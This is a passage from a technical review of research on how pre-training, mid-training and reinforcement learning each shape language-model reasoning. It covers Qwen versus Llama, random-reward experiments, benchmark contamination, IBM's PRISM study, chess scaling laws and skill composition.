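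The hybrid also depends on the thinking model at every token, because the thinking model reads the problem and the work so far, and its activity determines when to steer the base model and in which direction. The steering can therefore draw on everything the thinking model learned in training, including how to recognise that a line of reasoning has gone wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the base model can carry out many of the steps, but it doesn't show that knowing when to take them is a minor addition. It also can't separate the contribution of pre-training from that of mid-training.

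### New attention heads

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for new mechanisms in trained models by studying attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They identified the heads that most influenced a model's output on mathematics problems, then checked which ones joined this group during training. SFT added many heads to the group, and most of them stayed. GRPO added fewer, and they joined and left as the reward rose and fell. They conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways.

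These heads all existed in the starting model and were "new" only in that they had become influential. Some were useful before training. When Park and colleagues halved the strength of one group of GRPO's "new" heads in the starting model, the model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems to one. But the method doesn't always find heads that a model depends on. Switching off the new heads in a 7-billion-parameter distilled model raised its AIME score from 40% to 53%.

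### Good choices over a long task

Knowing when to use a skill matters more on a long task than on a short mathematics problem, and can determine whether the model succeeds at all, because small gains in reliability multiply over many steps. Suppose that on 1% of turns, a model makes a choice that ruins the whole attempt. Over 249 turns, the median for software engineering in Microsoft's training run, it will finish about 8% of tasks. If training cuts that rate to 0.1% without teaching the model any new operations, it will finish about 78%.

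Counting changed weights may not reveal this kind of improvement. When Hu and colleagues trained a model to act as an agent, 0.70% of its rounded weights changed at each step, only slightly more than the 0.60% to 0.61% they measured with other kinds of reinforcement learning.

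## How much of what reinforcement learning achieves depends on mid-training?

In early 2025, researchers who tried DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe on smaller models found that it worked well on Alibaba's Qwen models and poorly on Meta's Llama models. The algorithm, problems and rewards were the same, so the difference had to come from the base models. Neither company has published its full training data, so several groups looked for the cause by changing Llama until reinforcement learning worked on it.

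### Reasoning habits

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to combine a few numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined into 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

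The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama showed more of them than the smaller one, but it still rarely backtracked, so size alone doesn't produce the habit. These differences matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts.

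To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate those habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or beat Qwen. It did just as well when all the fine-tuning solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the habits. Copies of Llama fine-tuned on empty reasoning, or on placeholder tokens of the same length, stayed at about 30% to 35%. The habits are the most likely cause, because wrong solutions are unlikely to have taught Llama how to solve Countdown problems and longer answers alone didn't help.

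In a second experiment, the researchers moved this preparation from post-training to continued pre-training. They sorted mathematical web pages by how much of the four habits each page showed, then had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite each page as a question, a line of thought and an answer. This produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens, one rich in the habits and one nearly without them. Llama matched Qwen under reinforcement learning after training on the first set, but improved little after training on the second. The experiment used a single puzzle and a 3-billion-parameter model, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to require other habits.

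### Mid-training Llama

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the same divide on ordinary mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers gradually grew longer and its scores rose. Llama-3.2-3B tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

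The researchers then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens in each trial, varying the data and applying the same reinforcement learning afterwards. The quality of the mathematical web text mattered most. One collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro, led to large gains under reinforcement learning, while another, FineMath-4plus, led to small ones and did not stop the repetition. Short worked solutions helped only when the mix also contained 1% instruction-following data. Long chains of reasoning helped more but made reinforcement learning unstable, so the researchers had to raise the limit on answer length in stages to keep it from collapsing.

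In the final recipe, Llama models trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more as the rate fell. The second phase had three versions, which used training data with long reasoning, short reasoning or both. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 30.5% to 56.0% in the first phase and to between 56.1% and 64.4% in the second. Its score on MATH500 rose from 7.4% to 22.4%, then to between 25.8% and 31.4%. After reinforcement learning, the version trained with long reasoning performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

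Scores before reinforcement learning were a poor predictor of scores after it. At this size, the long-reasoning version had the lowest average of the three on four main tests before reinforcement learning, but did best afterward. In an earlier trial, Llama scored about the same after 70 billion tokens of mid-training as after 100 billion, but the longer mid-training led to better results under reinforcement learning.

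Some of the benefit of this mid-training came from another model's post-training. Solutions from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 made up 30% of the data in the last phase for the long-reasoning version, or about 6 billion tokens. Llama learned from these solutions by next-token prediction, but R1 had learned to reason this way partly through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues list mid-training without such distillation as future work.

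### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each attempt had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
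| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet they gave Qwen nearly three-quarters of the gain it got from correct ones. They mostly failed to help other model families. Llama and OLMo 2 models stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct ones. Qwen's gains from random and wrong rewards were also smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points to its score, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model's training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than all the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

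Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's use of code in its answers, which they call code reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on the rest. Reinforcement learning with any of the incorrect or uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to at least 90%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code.

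The researchers also induced the habit without training, by making Qwen begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, about half the gain from training with correct rewards. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code doesn't explain all of the gains from training, however. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH500. A prompt of meaningless placeholder text also raised Qwen's starting score considerably, so part of the gain from any reward may come from overcoming a poor prompt.

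Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of the baselines in this and other papers. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model prompted with a few worked examples.

### Memorised problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of problems released in May 2025, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. These results are very strong evidence that MATH500 was in Qwen's training data.

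They then generated new arithmetic problems, with long expressions of random numbers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, beyond what the researchers took to be the base model's ceiling. Random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that random rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. Their arithmetic experiment can't settle this, because a habit of writing Python without running it might help with a competition problem but not with a long calculation that needs precise decimals. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of the old answers can't explain. But Qwen stopped using code when they rewrote the same problems with a different story, so the habit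 seems tied to wording it had seen before.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. It tests the model on questions that it got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treats them as leaked. But the model could have learned to reason through some of these questions, so the paper assumes part of what its measurements should establish.

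### A bias in the algorithm

Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits, and neither memorization nor the use of code explains how. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, so random rewards should lower a token's probability as often as they raise it. In the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening to clipping, which guards against large updates.

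Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, clipping blocks updates that would raise the probability further but allows updates that lower it. Below 1 − ε, it blocks decreases and allows increases. If ε is 0.2, a token that started at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, and random rewards then tend to pull it back. A token that started at 90% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 108%, so nothing pulls it back after a rise. If it falls below its lower limit of 72%, random rewards tend to raise it again. Over many updates, this favours what the model already does most often.

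When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement over 650 steps, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. But lower entropy can't fully explain the gains, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites evidence that scores can improve whether entropy rises or falls. It also describes runs in which random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical, but barely changed its MATH score and lowered its AMC score when the prompts were ordinary conversations.

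The explanations are compatible, because clipping may strengthen existing habits, which may include both writing code and recalling leaked problems. In each case the useful behaviour came from next-token training. The results with random rewards are therefore a good reason for caution about research on Qwen, but weak evidence about what correct rewards can do. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose at first and later fell as its reasoning in words became more accurate. On new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards worked.

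### PRISM

All these studies concern Qwen or try to bring Llama up to Qwen's level. In IBM's broader PRISM study, Runwal and colleagues mid-trained seven base models from the Granite, LLaMA, Mistral and Nemotron-H families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens each. IBM Research counts more than 500 experiments.

The mid-training data combined general web pages and conversations with worked reasoning in mathematics alone, in mathematics and code, or in mathematics, code and science. Most of the benefit came early. In a 3-billion-parameter Granite model, the average mathematics score rose from 26.3% to 40.2% after 10 billion tokens, but had reached only 42.4% after 31 billion.

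The table gives results for the mix with all three subjects. The mathematics score is the average of the two AIME exams and MATH500, the code score is the average of LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, and the science score is the GPQA-Diamond result. The overall score is the average of the three subjects. The figures for reinforcement learning alone are rough because they come from taking the full pipeline's scores and subtracting the gaps that Runwal and colleagues report.

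| Model and training | Mathematics | Code | Science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B, base | 9.0% | 2.1% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| Mid-training only | 48.8% | 10.6% | 29.1% | 29.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | about 14% | about 4% | about 47% | about 22% |
| Both | 51.3% | 17.6% | 51.5% | 40.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | 2.2% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| Mid-training only | 36.4% | 5.8% | 21.0% | 21.1% |
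| Both | 39.8% | 13.2% | 36.0% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.6% | 0.1% | 26.9% | 9.2% |
| Mid-training only | 41.3% | 9.8% | 24.1% | 25.1% |
| Both | 48.1% | 15.6% | 41.8% | 35.1% |

Runwal and colleagues say that mid-training contributes most and reinforcement learning amplifies it. Granite's scores support this in some subjects but not others. In mathematics, mid-training alone added about 40 points. Reinforcement learning added roughly 5 points without mid-training and under 3 after it, so mid-training accounts for most of the gain whichever is counted first. In code, reinforcement learning added about 2 points to the base model and 7 to the mid-trained one, which is the interaction the researchers describe. In science, reinforcement learning alone produced most of the gain that Granite got from both stages together.

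That last result didn't hold for LLaMA-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning lowered their science scores below the base models' and left their AIME scores near zero. Reinforcement learning alone moderately improved Nemotron-H's AIME score, which Runwal and colleagues suggest is because its pre-training contained more mathematics.

The comparison also puts base models at a disadvantage. The researchers used the mid-trained Granite model to choose the problems for reinforcement learning, and in mathematics they kept only those it had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A base model would rarely solve such problems and so would rarely earn a reward. Easier problems might have helped it more, although Llama also made little progress on the moderately difficult ones in the OctoThinker experiments.

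Mid-training may also get too much credit because part of the jump in scores after it probably comes from learning to answer in the expected way. PRISM reports a starting score of 6.5% on MATH500 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but Wang and colleagues measured 20.8% for the same base model when its prompt included four worked examples. Answer lengths also suggest this effect. In a separate check on 200 MATH500 problems, Granite's answers grew from 120 tokens to 2,254 after mid-training, and its accuracy rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. Nemotron-H, which already scored 66.6% on these problems, slipped to 61.6% after mid-training and then rose to 83.0% with reinforcement learning.

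Mid-training Granite on shorter texts lowered its score on a test of finding information in 128,000-token inputs from 59.1% to 6.5%. Merging it with the base model and training it briefly on long texts raised the score to 42.2%.

### Science data and GPQA-Diamond

PRISM's most quoted finding is that science data in mid-training "unlocks" 17 to 28 points on GPQA-Diamond during reinforcement learning. Those points appear to be what reinforcement learning added to models that had already seen the science data, so they don't measure the difference that data made. LLaMA-3.1-8B gained 18 points, Mistral-7B 19, Granite 22 and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small 28, while Nemotron-H gained only 9.

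We can measure how much the results of reinforcement learning depend on mid-training by comparing models that had the same reinforcement learning but different mid-training. Granite reached 52.9% with science data in mid-training and 35.5% without it, a difference of about 17 points. In LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the difference was 11 to 13 points, which is still large for a change in the mid-training data mix. Adding science problems to reinforcement learning instead of mid-training raised or lowered scores by about 2 points at most.

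GPQA-Diamond offers four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored below that both before mid-training (20.2%) and after it (21.0%), and its ability in science became visible only once reinforcement learning began.

### Large and small changes to the weights

Runwal and colleagues also measured how far each stage moved the weights, counting a weight as changed if it moved by at least 1% of its size. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights in both models they examined, while reinforcement learning changed about 5%. The total movement in mid-training was 580 times as large as in reinforcement learning for Granite and 370 times as large for Nemotron-H.

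Counts of changed weights predict gains in ability poorly, so it is more useful to compare reinforcement learning with and without mid-training. Reinforcement learning changed about 4% of Granite's weights in both cases, largely in the same parts of the network, but the resulting scores in mathematics and code were far apart. Mid-training with and without science data moved the weights almost equally far, but in noticeably different directions. The effect of a change depended on where the model started and which way its weights moved, and neither could be reliably inferred from how far they moved.

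### Reasoning data early or late

If mid-training works by supplying examples of reasoning, a developer might be able to supply them during fine-tuning instead. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Front-Loading Reasoning* by pre-training 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens. One model saw only general text, mathematics and code. For three others, 20% of the mix was question-and-answer data with worked reasoning, taken from a large, varied collection, a small, high-quality one, or both. The researchers then put all the models through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data.

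After fine-tuning on the small high-quality collection, the model without early reasoning data averaged 29.9% across mathematics, science, code and instruction following. The three models with it averaged 37.3%, 46.7% and 51.0%. Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the first model's average to 34.0%, still below the lowest of the other three. Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning can't make up for weak early training.

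Their experiment doesn't quite support that. The models with early reasoning data got it in both stages and saw much more of it. The early data made up 20 per cent of a trillion tokens, or 200 billion. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, which would have to average more than 40,000 tokens each to match that amount, and the limit was 32,000. Doubling a much smaller quantity tests whether a modest amount of extra data closes the gap, not whether the same data works equally well when added late. More data doesn't always help, though. In another test, doubling the fine-tuning examples of mixed quality lowered a model's mathematics average by 5 points.

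Akter and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the first model and to the one trained on both collections. Because they had controlled the data from the start of pre-training, comparing their models' scores leaves fewer unknowns about what later stages added than comparing published base models does.

| Test | Reasoning data early? | After pre-training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
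|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH500 | No | 47.2% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K and MATH500 | Yes | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | No | 47.1% | 38.9% |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | Yes | 54.5% | 64.9% |

The paper's claim that the advantage from early reasoning data grows at every stage holds in science but not on the two mathematics tests used throughout, where the gap shrank from 25 points to 12. The science gap grew partly because the model without early reasoning data scored lower after post-training than before. In mathematics, scores near 100% have less room to rise, and the gap in log-odds stayed almost the same. On the harder 2024 AIME, the model with early reasoning data finished at 45.2% and the other at 12.3%, but without a score from before post-training we can't tell how that gap changed.

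Some of the early data also had a delayed effect, as in the OctoThinker trials. The average score after pre-training was 64.1% with or without the small high-quality collection added to the large varied one. After identical fine-tuning, the model pre-trained on both collections averaged 4 points higher than the one pre-trained on the large collection alone.

### Preparation and the finished ability

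One can accept all these results and still object that preparing a model for reinforcement learning isn't the same as giving it the final ability. The best evidence for this objection comes from Gandhi and colleagues, who prepared Llama with solutions that were all wrong. Llama learned to win at Countdown only through the reinforcement learning that followed. The preparation was necessary for the gain but tiny compared with it. Such preparation also doesn't have to come from mid-training. Before reinforcement learning starts, *SkillFactory* teaches a model habits such as checking and retrying by fine-tuning it on its own rearranged attempts, without a stronger teacher.

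The objection is weaker for PRISM's mathematics scores, where mid-training did far more than prepare models for reinforcement learning. It is hardest to judge for science. LLaMA-3.1-8B still scored no better than chance after mid-training on science data, and its whole gain, to 36.0%, came during reinforcement learning. But without the science data, the same reinforcement learning took it only to about 25%, so most of the gain needed both stages, like the 25 shared points in the earlier invented example.

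The chance-level score may also partly reflect trouble with the question format. Runwal and colleagues credit some of their later science gains to varying the wording of the instructions during reinforcement learning.

They do see signs that reinforcement learning adds something new. Granite gradually learned to solve programming problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts after mid-training. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the mid-trained model couldn't solve these problems. But programming scores were still rising when the runs ended after hundreds of steps. Longer runs would probably have increased reinforcement learning's share of the gain on the same mid-trained models.

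## What do experiments that control every stage show?

Runwal and colleagues chose the data for mid-training but could not control what Granite or LLaMA had learned before it, so some of the later gains may have depended on similar problems in the pre-training data. Several groups have avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on data they generated or selected. They know which problems a model has seen, and they can change one stage of training while keeping the rest the same.

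### Word problems with a known history

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained models with 100 million parameters only on synthetic arithmetic problems. To make each problem, a program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It then fills in numbers and turns the graph into a story.

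One of their problems, in simpler wording, is this: Westhaven has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford. The number of elementary schools in Evervale equals the number of high schools there plus the number of medical schools in Westhaven. If Evervale has 22 schools in total, how many are high schools? Westhaven has 8 schools, so Brightford has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16. If Evervale has x high schools, it has x + 2 elementary schools, so 16 + x + (x + 2) = 22 and x = 2.

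The number of arithmetic operations sets a problem's difficulty, and the story sets its context, so the same graph could be presented as a problem about zoo animals or film festivals. An answer counts as correct only if the final number and every intermediate quantity match the graph, which rules out the lucky guesses that complicated the sampling studies.

### Just beyond what pre-training covered

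The researchers pre-trained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, it could solve nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained copies of this model with GRPO, each on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every copy improved at pass@1 and none improved at pass@128, the pattern Yue and colleagues had found in published models. On longer problems, the result depended on the training range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. When the model trained on problems with 7 to 10 or 17 to 20 operations, the reward soon stopped rising. The model had little left to learn from the easy problems and almost never earned a reward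 on the hardest ones.

The gain on 15 to 20 operations is good evidence of acquisition. Nobody had shown the model a solution with more than ten operations, so it can't have been recalling one. Its usual success rate on these problems must have been far below 1%, since a rate of 1% would have given a pass@128 of 72%. But the model had learned every operation in pre-training, so part of the gain may be greater reliability at each step.

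Zhang, Neubig and Yue also kept the reinforcement learning problems fixed at 11 to 14 operations and varied how many of the harder problems the model saw in pre-training. Seeing more harder problems always led to a better final model. But reinforcement learning added the most when those problems made up only 20% of the pre-training data, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by over 22 points. When they made up a larger share, the base model was already better, so reinforcement learning had less room to improve it.

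### How much earlier exposure a new context needs

In another experiment, the researchers pre-trained models on zoo problems of every length but only on school problems with two operations. They varied the share of school problems from zero to 10%, then applied reinforcement learning to an equal mix of zoo and school problems of every length.

Reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's reasoning to schools when school problems made up none or only 0.1% of pre-training. When they made up 1%, it worked even on school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Some of the model's correct solutions to the longer school problems were structured differently from the solutions to the zoo problems, so the model wasn't only copying familiar solutions with new nouns.

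The 1% figure depends on the lengths of the school problems in pre-training. When they covered every length, 0.1% was enough for models to improve on school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When 1% of the pre-training data was two-operation school problems, reinforcement learning needed some school problems too. Raising their share of the reinforcement learning data to about 10% increased pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points, while a share of 1% or less had little effect.

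### Mid-training and reinforcement learning at equal compute

To compare the two stages fairly, the researchers converted the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Ordinary training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. In their version of GRPO, the model writes an attempt (2 operations per parameter and token), a reference copy reads it (2), and the model trains on it (6), for a total of 10, or 5/3 of the usual cost. This gives

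T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L

where N is the number of problems, r is the number of attempts at each and L is the length of an attempt in tokens, including the question. With 6 attempts of 2,048 tokens, one problem costs as much as mid-training on 20,480 tokens.

The researchers then divided a fixed training budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning in different proportions. Both stages used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations, but mid-training provided worked solutions and reinforcement learning provided only rewards. On problems in that range, a split of 80% mid-training and 20% reinforcement learning gave the highest single-attempt accuracy. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a little mid-training followed by a larger share of reinforcement learning worked better, and beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

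That advantage depended on the budget. Once the budget reached the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens, nearly as much as pre-training, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. In this setting, mid-training seems to have reduced the compute needed to reach some abilities without being necessary for them.

### Chess from the first game

The arithmetic models were all the same size. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied model size, pre-training data and reinforcement learning together. They used chess because millions of recorded games are available, a computer can check every move, and even a very small model can learn to play reasonably well.

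One study pre-trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the chess website Lichess. Each move is four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. The pre-training data excluded every game that contained a position from the puzzles used for later training or testing.

Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible lines of play before choosing one. A pre-trained model with 200 million parameters supplied these lines for models of every size, so for the smallest ones this stage was partly distillation. In the last stage, GRPO trained the models on puzzles with one correct solution and rewarded them only if every move was right.

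### A joint scaling law

From 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues derived a formula for the share of puzzles a model solves at the first attempt, R:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

N is the number of parameters and T the number of pre-training tokens. L is the pre-training loss on held-out human games, which depends on N and T. C_RL is the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The function f gives the score a model should reach at the reference amount, and g gives the number of points it gains each time C_RL grows tenfold. The two functions have the forms

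f(L) = a + b · e^(−cL)

g(N, T) = d + h · log₁₀ T + j · log₁₀ N

where the letters from a to j stand for constants fitted to the data. Lower loss raises f. More pre-training tokens raise g, so the same reinforcement learning achieves more. The number of tokens has a larger effect on g than the number of parameters. In refits that each left out one model size, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

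According to the fitted constants, a model with a pre-training loss of 0.50 should solve about 10% of puzzles of intermediate difficulty after fine-tuning and 24% after the reference amount of reinforcement learning. A model with a loss of 0.48 should solve about 13% and 30%. Better pre-training raises both the score before reinforcement learning and the gain from it, which grows from about 14 points to 18. So pre-training loss can predict the final score very well even when more than half of that score appears only during reinforcement learning.

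The formula was fairly accurate within the range of the experiments. Its typical error was about 2 points on runs left out of the fit, but nearly 5 when the researchers left out every run of their largest model, which had 680 million parameters. In the formula, progress rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, which can't continue indefinitely. 10²⁰ is at the top of the range the researchers tested, so f is an extrapolation for all but the largest runs.

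### How to divide the compute

Shen and colleagues used the formula to search for the best way to divide a fixed budget. The recommended share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, still well below SemiAnalysis's estimates for the leading companies. Small departures from the best split hardly changed the predicted score, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. With a small budget, continuing pre-training was better because reinforcement learning on a weak model achieved little. As the budget grew, further pre-training brought smaller returns and the best share for reinforcement learning increased.

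These percentages measure single-attempt accuracy. When models had 16 attempts (pass@16), reinforcement learning helped the smallest model but barely changed the larger models' results, and sometimes lowered them slightly. For this measure, more pre-training was often the better use of compute. The best division of compute depends on whether a developer wants a model that is right the first time or one that can find the answer in several attempts.

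### What happened to the chess moves

Karan and Du proposed that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the probabilities a model already has. Chess allows a direct test because each position has few enough legal moves that researchers can estimate every move's probability before and after training. In a model with 50 million parameters, the best single exponent for sharpening the original move probabilities was 1.35 after 750 training steps, but it explained only 17% of the change in those probabilities. Training sharpened the choice much more in some positions than in others. This doesn't refute Karan and Du, because the chess test sharpened single moves, while they sharpened whole answers, including the reasoning.

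On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often promoted correct moves from outside the top three that had started with a probability below 5%, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery. On these harder puzzles, it also more often strengthened the most probable wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95%. During reinforcement learning, the correct move rose from near zero to first place, but a different wrong move also kept a substantial probability.

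"Discovery" is too strong a word for some of these cases. The puzzles have roughly 24 legal moves per position, so a model choosing at random would pick any given move about 4% of the time. At that rate, the chance of picking it at least once in 128 attempts is more than 99%. But solving a puzzle usually takes several correct moves in a row, so a full solution could still be very rare.

The mix of discoveries and strengthened errors helps explain why pass@1 rose much more than pass@16. The choice of training puzzles may also have contributed. About 70% of the puzzles used for reinforcement learning came from the two easiest of five levels. In the arithmetic experiments, training on problems the model could already solve never raised pass@128.

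### Combining known skills

The arithmetic models had seen operations combined in pre-training and had to learn longer combinations. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it had practised only separately. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they didn't control pre-training. They controlled the skills by giving 25 string operations meaningless names such as "func_16", which the model couldn't have seen before the experiment or guessed the meaning of. One operation reverses a string and another removes repeated neighbouring letters, so applying both to "hello" gives "oleh".

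In the first stage, the model used each function's definition to solve examples. The researchers kept its correct answers, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, it practised either single functions or pairs. The tests combined functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

| Training in the second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
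|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also helped with longer combinations. Accuracy on four functions rose from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised combining more than two. Before this training, the model ignored the combination in over half of its answers to three-function problems, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards it never did this, and its most common error was carrying out a single function incorrectly.

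The habit of combining skills carried over to another task. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues had used, and then trained it with reinforcement learning only on string problems. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

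The comparison with fine-tuning covers only a model trained on its own successful attempts, not one trained on good solutions written by someone else. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a different result when supervised examples come first. On problems with four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice the token budget. Supervised training on combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Most of the gain came from imitation, and reinforcement learning worked only once the model was succeeding often enough to earn rewards.

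Yuan and colleagues also challenge the conclusions that Yue and colleagues drew from pass@k. On problems with five functions, reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs gave the model a lead of 4 points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024. They take the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill, but a gap can also widen when both models have the ability and one is much less reliable. If one model succeeds in 4% of attempts and the other in 0.1%, the gap is about 4 points at one attempt, 36 at 1,024 and practically zero at 10,000. The result does show that the training made problems solvable within a number of attempts that would otherwise have been too small, which counts as acquisition under Li and Liu's definition.

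### When models fail to combine skills

As in Qu's experiments, having the separate skills is not always enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on algebra problems in which each part depends on the result of the previous one. When the fine-tuning data included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. When the data included no two-part problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the models could solve each part separately.

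This experiment and the one by Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty for their models, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Yuan and colleagues used pairs, which their model could often solve given enough attempts. The algebra models started with problems that had at least three parts. A model that has never combined two skills may almost never earn a reward on a problem that combines three.

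The training problems also have to require combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning and often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on isolated skills may not carry over to combined tasks, and that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

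Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite limit in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, which tested models on questions about invented biographies. Some questions required facts the model had memorised, others required facts in the prompt, and the hardest required both. Reinforcement learning taught a model to combine the two kinds of reasoning only if supervised fine-tuning had first taught it each kind separately.

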